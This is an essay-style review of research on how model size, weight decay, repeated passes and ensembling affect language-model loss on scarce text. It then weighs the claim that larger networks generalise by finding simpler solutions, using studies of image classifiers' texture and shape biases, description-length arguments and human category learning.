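Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They first used the standard weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each model size. Increasing parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, did worse than the one with 600 million, perhaps partly because it had fewer layers. When every model made four passes over the data, training loss kept falling with size while the loss on new text rose,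 the usual sign of overfitting.

They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best settings were as follows.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Weight decay | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew, and closely followed

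loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. But when the group gave every model the weight decay that suited the smallest one, loss no longer fell consistently with size. Larger models did better only if the penalty grew with them. Kim and colleagues compare this to linear regression, in which the right penalty removes the double descent peak.

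The larger of these models had room to memorise everything. At a loss of about 3.5 nats per token, the 200 million tokens contain about a billion bits that the models could not predict. By Morris and colleagues' figure, 300 million parameters could just about hold that much, and 1.4 billion could hold five times as much. But a strong penalty discourages a perfect fit, and eight passes give little opportunity to memorise. The experiment shows that a large model can do well on scarce text by trading some fit for smaller weights. It does not test which of the possible perfect fits training would find.

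Three studies from 2026 support the need for a stronger penalty. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Its loss was 3.88 with the standard weight decay and 3.42 after they tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the text together. They also tried training on a second copy of the text with random tokens hidden, so that the model could not rely on every detail of a passage. Combined with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by another 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Having little training text also hurt larger models more.

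Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimated the harm from repetition. In the simplest version of their formula, overfitting adds

P · R · N/U

to the loss, where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens in the training text, and P a fitted constant. Doubling the model therefore doubles the harm from each extra pass. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

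*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that the best weight decay rose by about 32% when the number of parameters doubled, rose by 58% when the number of passes doubled, and fell by 45% when the amount of text doubled. If developers keep such settings fixed at every size, as an earlier recipe did, the paper predicts that the loss for 100 million tokens will improve to 3.35 at best and then get worse with more computation.

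Baron and colleagues avoided this by tuning the settings and averaging the predictions of several models, which brought the loss below 3.20. A larger model overfits sooner, but adding models to an average usually reduces overfitting. Kim and colleagues also found that averaging helped on their 200 million tokens. Just three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged together, reached a loss below 3.43, their estimated limit for a single model. This fits the variance account of double descent, in which averaging cancels differences due to chance. Kim and colleagues mention that averaging may also help because each model learns different useful features of the text.

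### Three reasons for gains from scale

A larger language model could do better than a smaller one for at least three reasons:

1. It can represent more, including facts and patterns that the smaller model has no room for.
2. It learns more from each token, so it gets further with the same text.
3. Its training prefers better solutions among those that fit equally well.

A larger language model might reach a lower loss because it can represent more patterns, because training finds good solutions more easily, or because training tends to produce simpler solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Only the third explanation would support the claim that larger networks generalise better because they find simpler solutions, and comparing losses cannot separate the three. The empirical formula for the loss of language models contains a term, A/N^α, that shrinks as the number of parameters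 N grows. Lovelace and colleagues describe it as the extra loss from a model being too small to represent all the patterns in language. But researchers fit the formula to the losses that training reached, so the term would look the same if small models could represent better solutions and training failed to find them.

Limited capacity surely matters for factual knowledge. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scores lower than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, and attributes this to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks, V4-Flash achieves comparable results if it can write out more of its reasoning first. DeepSeek trained both models on almost the same amount of text, but this comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of size.

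Kim and colleagues found that limited capacity was not the main obstacle for language models trained on scarce text. They averaged eight models of 300 million parameters each, used the result to generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. Using text generated by a single model of the same size still lowered the loss to about 3.43. The loss of 3.36 is also lower than the group expects from direct training on the original text at any model size, so a model with 300 million parameters can represent a better solution than they expect direct training to find. Similarly, Peleg and Hein found that narrow image classifiers could represent good solutions that gradient descent did not find from a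 few dozen images.

The evidence that larger models learn more from each token is less direct. Lovelace and colleagues trained two models on 500 million tokens, using the same amount of computation for each. The model with 700 million parameters reached a loss of 3.02 nats after ten passes over the data, while the one with 2.2 billion reached 2.88 after three. The larger model could have reached a lower loss because it learned more from each token, but also because it could represent more functions or because fewer passes gave it less opportunity to overfit.

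Researchers have to compare models with the same loss to test whether training favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) did this and found that larger models still performed better on downstream tasks, the specific jobs people use a pre-trained model for. Among models with the same architecture and loss, those trained for longer also did better, as did those trained with a standard algorithm instead of one meant to produce poor solutions. Training must therefore favour some solutions over others in ways that the loss does not measure.

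Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing Hubinger's claim. But two models with the same average loss can do well on different passages, so the larger one may still hold more knowledge that is useful for the new task. Better performance on that task also does not show that the larger model's solution is simpler. Because the comparison holds the loss equal, it cannot explain why larger models usually reach a lower loss.

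### Fine-tuning on small data sets

Perfect fits are much easier to reach in fine-tuning, when developers continue training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the shopper writes a thousand questions about mangoes, each with an answer of 100 tokens. A model with three billion parameters then has 30,000 parameters for every token it has to predict. Even at 10 bits per token, memorising the answers would take only a million bits, and the model could hold about 11 billion by Morris and colleagues' figure. After enough passes through the examples, it could fit every answer exactly, and its behaviour on other questions would depend on which of the possible perfect fits training had reached.

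The results on double descent are more relevant to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal. In linear regression, gradient descent without a penalty ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, which may not be the one with the smallest norm. If something similar holds for language models, fine-tuning tends to find solutions close to the pre-trained model, whether or not they are simple in any other sense. A larger model may then do better after fine-tuning because it was already better before it.

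Kim and colleagues tested some of their methods on Llama 3.2 3B, a model that had already finished pre-training. They trained it further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. That is more than one token per parameter, so the setting is far from the example of the shopper with a thousand possible answers. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average accuracy |
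|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings | 30.6% |
| The same with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same with smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| Average of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2% |

Repeated passes and averaging helped, as they had when the group trained models from scratch, but stronger weight decay did not. One possible reason is that weight decay pulls weights towards zero, away from what the model learned in pre-training. If so, the size of the weights is the wrong measure of simplicity for a fine-tuned model, and their distance from the pre-trained weights may be a better one. The experiment used a single model size, so it does not show whether a larger model would have found a better solution from the same four billion tokens.

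## Is a person's concept of a dog simpler than an image classifier's?

Hubinger ended his post *Inductive biases stick around* by writing that larger models generalise better not because they are more complex "but because they're actually simpler". Matthew Barnett found this implausible and asked in the comments whether it meant that a human's model of a dog should be simpler than an image classifier's. That would seem to follow, since a brain has far more connections than an image classifier has weights.

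Hubinger replied that he had limited his claim to models that fit the same data set perfectly, and that this was the only comparison double descent "definitely" supports. He thought double descent also suggested that larger models tend to be better at finding simple solutions in general. But he expected a person's concept of a dog to be more complicated than a machine learning model's, however well the brain applies Occam's razor, because people have presumably learned about dogs from far more data than any such model.

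He also edited the last sentence of the post to say that larger models can generalise better "not just by fitting the data better, but also by being simpler". The original wording did not allow for the possibility that a larger model does better because it has learned more, and a person who has spent years around dogs has probably learned more about them than an image classifier has.

### More examples can justify a longer concept

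According to Hubinger's reply, a brain can be better than a classifier at finding simple solutions and still end up with a more complicated one. The two-part code shows how both can be true. It adds the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number needed to encode the labels using that model.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a crude concept of a dog takes 1,000 bits to describe, and encoding each label with it takes 0.10 bits more than a perfect predictor would need. A rich concept takes 50,000 bits to describe, but only 0.02 excess bits per label. After n examples the totals are

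1,000 + 0.10n for the crude concept,

50,000 + 0.02n for the rich one.

They are equal when n = 49,000/0.08 = 612,500.

| Examples | Total with the crude concept | Total with the rich concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 bits | 50,200 bits |
| 612,500 | 62,250 bits | 62,250 bits |
| 10 million | 1,001,000 bits | 250,000 bits |

A learner that always finds the shortest total description will use the crude concept after 10,000 examples and the rich one after 10 million, even though its preference for simplicity hasn't changed. A second learner that is worse at compressing might need 80,000 bits for the rich concept. With only 10,000 examples, it would still have a shorter concept than the first learner has after 10 million.

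The fixed-data comparison in Hubinger's reply concerns perfect fits, for which the labels take almost no bits to encode. Here too, more data can make the shortest perfect fit longer but never shorter, because each new example can only rule out functions that fitted all the earlier ones.

Marty and colleagues accurately predicted such crossovers for networks trained on coloured and watermarked digits. In one of their main experiments, a digit's colour matched its label three times out of four, and its shape always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many.

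In the other, the networks stopped relying on the digit's shape once they had enough data. Shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless because the researchers used two opposite colour codes equally often, but a watermark at the edge of the image identified the code. A network that had memorised all 100 watermarks could therefore combine them with colour to get every label right. Networks relied most on shape with a moderate amount of data, then switched to watermarks and colour with more. Adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

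A longer concept is not always closer to a human one. With enough photographs, a classifier might benefit from learning which camera or kennel a picture came from.

The experiment supports Hubinger's point about data, but the researchers did not vary the size of the network. They used small perceptrons, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and small images of 32 by 32 pixels, because estimating a description length meant training a new network for every amount of data. They also measured the complexity of a clue by how quickly the same kind of network learned it. A person might learn the shape of a digit from very few examples but be unable to learn a hundred random watermarks, so these bit counts don't apply to human concepts.

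### Texture and small patches

Experiments from the late 2010s suggested that image classifiers had crude concepts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had people and convolutional networks sort 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, the figure was 22.1%.

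In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed that a classifier can classify images well without looking at whole objects. Their BagNets score each small patch of a picture separately for every class, then average the scores, so the arrangement of the patches makes no difference. For such a network, five loose wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than the two wheels in a photograph of a whole bicycle.

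A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from pictures of 224 by 224, had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. The patches that mattered most were sometimes outside the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

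Some ordinary networks behaved similarly, though they were not built this way. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures in a way that kept the local textures but destroyed the overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise.

These classifiers had learned what their task required. Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet by repainting every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, with the same architecture and number of weights as before. BagNets did badly on the repainted pictures. The one with the smallest patches, 9 by 9 pixels, had a top-five accuracy of 10%, compared with 70% on ordinary ImageNet.

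A crude concept in this sense need not have a short description. A BagNet represents each patch with 2,048 numbers and has a separate weight for each number and class, so its last step alone uses about two million weights, although nobody in these studies tried to compress the networks. But a BagNet is simple by one of the measures in the section on smoothness, the number of inputs that interact. Pixels can interact in its class scores only if they lie in the same patch, whereas a concept based on the whole outline of a dog must combine pixels from opposite ends of the picture.

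### Newer classifiers

Later work has questioned the texture test and found that many newer networks see more like people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed pictures had texture across the background as well as on the object, which favoured texture in networks that add up local evidence. The texture samples also contained pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that researchers cannot expect to give identical psychological tests even to two biological species, because their senses, motives and movements differ.

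Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose names from a list. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

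| Observer | Weights | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 25.6 million | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 25.6 million | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 30.0 million | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 86.6 million | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 86.6 million | 96% | 76% | 95% |

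The older ResNet-50 depended much more on local shape than on texture. Modern training brought the same network's results much closer to people's, and CLIP's were the closest. EfficientNet is slightly larger than the ResNets but did worst when local shape was disrupted, so size does not explain the differences. The test is limited because shuffling adds artificial edges and because a ResNet-50 already classified most of the pictures with high confidence.

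Accuracy on a picture cut into nine pieces might also stay at 97% of its original level because the pieces alone are enough to identify the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues used a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They generated 72 pairs of pictures, using the same 16 square pieces for both pictures in a pair but arranging them to look like different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. There were nine possible animals, and a network scored only if it got both pictures in a pair right, which guessing would achieve about once in 81 attempts.

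| Network | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 24% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP, trained on pictures and text | 78% |

The best of the 86 networks performed almost as well as humans. SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 75% and 76%, so we can tell little from that accuracy about which concept a network has learned. The remedy proposed by Geirhos and colleagues, training on repainted pictures, hardly improved the score. It may have taught networks to ignore texture without teaching them to see whole shapes.

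Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations of the pictures. In a ResNet-50, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces remained more alike than those of two wolves made of different pieces, through the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained on pictures and text, the representations of the two wolves were more alike by the later layers, which is closer to what most people would call having a concept of a wolf.

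The evidence that classifiers are crude is therefore partly out of date. It is also weak evidence that crude concepts come from small networks, because networks of the same size differ so much depending on their training.

### How much a child sees

Whether a person's data set is larger than a classifier's, as Hubinger assumed, depends on what one counts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives human sensory input as about a billion bits per second. At that rate, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day receives about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits in five years. The 1.28 million training pictures in ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, contain about 1.5 × 10¹² bits before compression, about one fifty-thousandth of the child's total.

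But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. If the eyes settle on something about three times a second, a child takes roughly 240 million glances in five years. That is still far more than the number of pictures in ImageNet, but Doshi and colleagues' collection includes ResNet-50s trained on about a billion pictures.

A classifier does, however, see far more labelled dogs than a child does. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, with about 1,300 pictures of each, so a classifier trains on well over 100,000 labelled dogs. To match that, a child would have to look at a dog while hearing the word "dog" more than fifty times a day for five years. Most children learn the word from far fewer examples, presumably because they have already learned a lot about animals and objects without anyone naming them, and because evolution has shaped their brains.

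Hubinger's assumption is therefore reasonable if the data set includes everything a child has seen, but not if it includes only examples of dogs. These rough calculations estimate how much experience could justify a long concept, not how long the concept is.

### Short rules and wasteful categories

In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that people find a yes-or-no concept easier to learn when the shortest logical formula for it is short. The formula for "soft and brown" mentions each property once. Using only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formula for "soft or brown, but not both" mentions each property twice, as in "soft and not brown, or brown and not soft". People should therefore find the second concept harder to learn, even though both depend on the same two properties.

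*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), a study of everyday categories, seems to point the other way. It compared language models with experiments from the 1970s in which people judged how good an example each item was of its category. A dress, for instance, is a more typical item of clothing than a sticking plaster. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers sorted each model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, into clusters.

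All of the models, more than 40, produced clusters that agreed with the human categories better than chance. Size was not decisive here either, since a version of BERT with 340 million weights matched or beat models a hundred times larger. But the models captured little of the structure inside each category. For most, the correlation with people's judgements of which members are typical was below 0.2.

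To compare compression, Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories by

complexity + β × spread,

where β sets how much spread matters. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. Complexity is log₂ of the number of items, minus the average of log₂ of the size of each item's category. Eight animals in a single category have a complexity of 0 bits, in two categories of four they have 1 bit, and in eight categories of one they have 3 bits. A low score means that the categories are few and tight.

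The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people use "inefficient" categories that preserve more nuance and may be more useful for flexible reasoning.

The comparison may favour the models because the group formed the models' clusters with k-means, an algorithm that looks for the categories with the smallest spread, and spread is half of what the score measures. For example, suppose a model places four animals on a line, mainly by how well they fly, with the robin at 1, the bat at 2, the mouse at 9 and the penguin at 10.

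| Grouping | Complexity | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| k-means: robin and bat, mouse and penguin | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| People: robin and penguin, bat and mouse | 1 bit | 16.25 |

If people group robins with penguins because both lay eggs, their category will look very wasteful in a representation that leaves out egg-laying. A poor score on a model's embeddings therefore doesn't show that people compress less, because they may be compressing other information.

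Other researchers consider efficient compression to be the principle behind human categories. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how they apply it to colour words. Each colour stands for a range of similar colours that the eye can barely tell apart. A speaker compresses these into words, and a good vocabulary uses few bits while preserving as much as possible of what the speaker meant. A language with a single colour word would be as simple as possible, but the word wouldn't help a listener work out which colour was meant. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) argue that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle. They also found that some leading models settle on low-complexity categories. Their work agrees with Shani and colleagues about some models, but not with the idea that human categories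 are inefficient.

Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Feldman's participants learned artificial rules about properties they could already see, so his result is about how hard it is to add a new rule to what a person knows. Shani and colleagues measured how tightly familiar categories fit a model's embeddings, and the research on colour words measured how well a vocabulary serves a listener. None of these studies estimated the number of bits in a person's concept of a dog.

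### Recognising dogs and knowing about them

An image classifier labels photographs. A person also uses their concept of a dog to decide whether to stroke one, predict that it may chase a cat, and follow a conversation about a neighbour's puppy. If we compared all of that knowledge with a classifier, the person's concept would be more complicated just because it has more uses. A fairer comparison includes only the part of the person's knowledge that maps a photograph to the answer "dog" or "not a dog".

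The range of pictures matters even if the only question is whether a picture shows a dog. Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognised objects from silhouettes and line drawings much better than the networks did. In the invented example, suppose one picture in ten is a drawing, and the crude concept needs 1 excess bit for each drawing because it relies on fur. Its average excess rises from 0.10 to 0.19 bits per picture. If the rich concept's average stays at 0.02, it gives the shorter total description after about 288,000 examples instead of 612,500. A learner that must handle a wider range of pictures therefore has reason to adopt a longer concept sooner.

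### What a concept adds to the rest

A person who learns what a dog is already knows about legs, fur, and how an animal looks from behind. Suppose that 45,000 of the 50,000 bits in the rich concept describe things that apply equally to other animals. For someone who knows those things, the concept of a dog adds only 5,000 bits, and using it gives a shorter total description than the crude concept after 50,000 examples. Concepts of a hundred animals would take 545,000 bits if the shared knowledge were described once, compared with five million if each concept were described from scratch.

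Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training does the same for networks. A pre-trained network has already learned much of the structure in its data, so a complicated solution takes fewer additional bits and becomes worthwhile with fewer examples. This could help explain how a child can learn a rich concept of a dog from a few examples.

For the classifier, too, we should count only what each class adds. A BagNet has only 2,048 weights specific to each class, or about 66,000 bits at 32 bits per weight, and it shares the rest across all classes. Adding a breed to a trained network therefore takes few bits too, and nobody knows whether it takes more or fewer than adding one to a person's knowledge.

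Hubinger's guess that a person's concept of a dog is longer than a classifier's seems right if we count everything the concept depends on, which would include much of what the person knows about the visible world. If we count only what the concept adds to that knowledge, the person's could well be shorter, because the person already knows so much.

### The concept and the definition

People can also state rules, and those are certainly short. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, whether people talk fast or slowly. So a ten-second definition, such as "a tame relative of the wolf that barks, wags its tail and comes in many shapes", takes about 400 bits. That is fewer than the crude concept in the invented example needs, and a tiny fraction of the bits in any classifier.

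But nobody could program a computer to find dogs in photographs from those 400 bits alone. The definition works because the listener already knows what wolves and tails look like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes language as a compressor that relies on a codebook shared by speaker and listener, and the length of a message doesn't include the length of the codebook.

A preference for short rules also doesn't show that people store rules. *On the hazards of relating representations and inductive biases* (2023) criticises researchers who infer from the success of models based on logical formulas or programs that human thought is made of such formulas. A learner's tendency to reach certain conclusions doesn't show how it represents them. For example, Mingard and colleagues' neural networks favoured rules with short descriptions, although the networks contained only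 weights. A person may likewise learn "soft and brown" faster than "soft or brown, but not both" without having either formula in mind. The judgements Shani and colleagues collected also fit poorly with a stored definition, because people treat a sticking plaster as a poor example of clothing, whereas a definition would make it either clothing or not.
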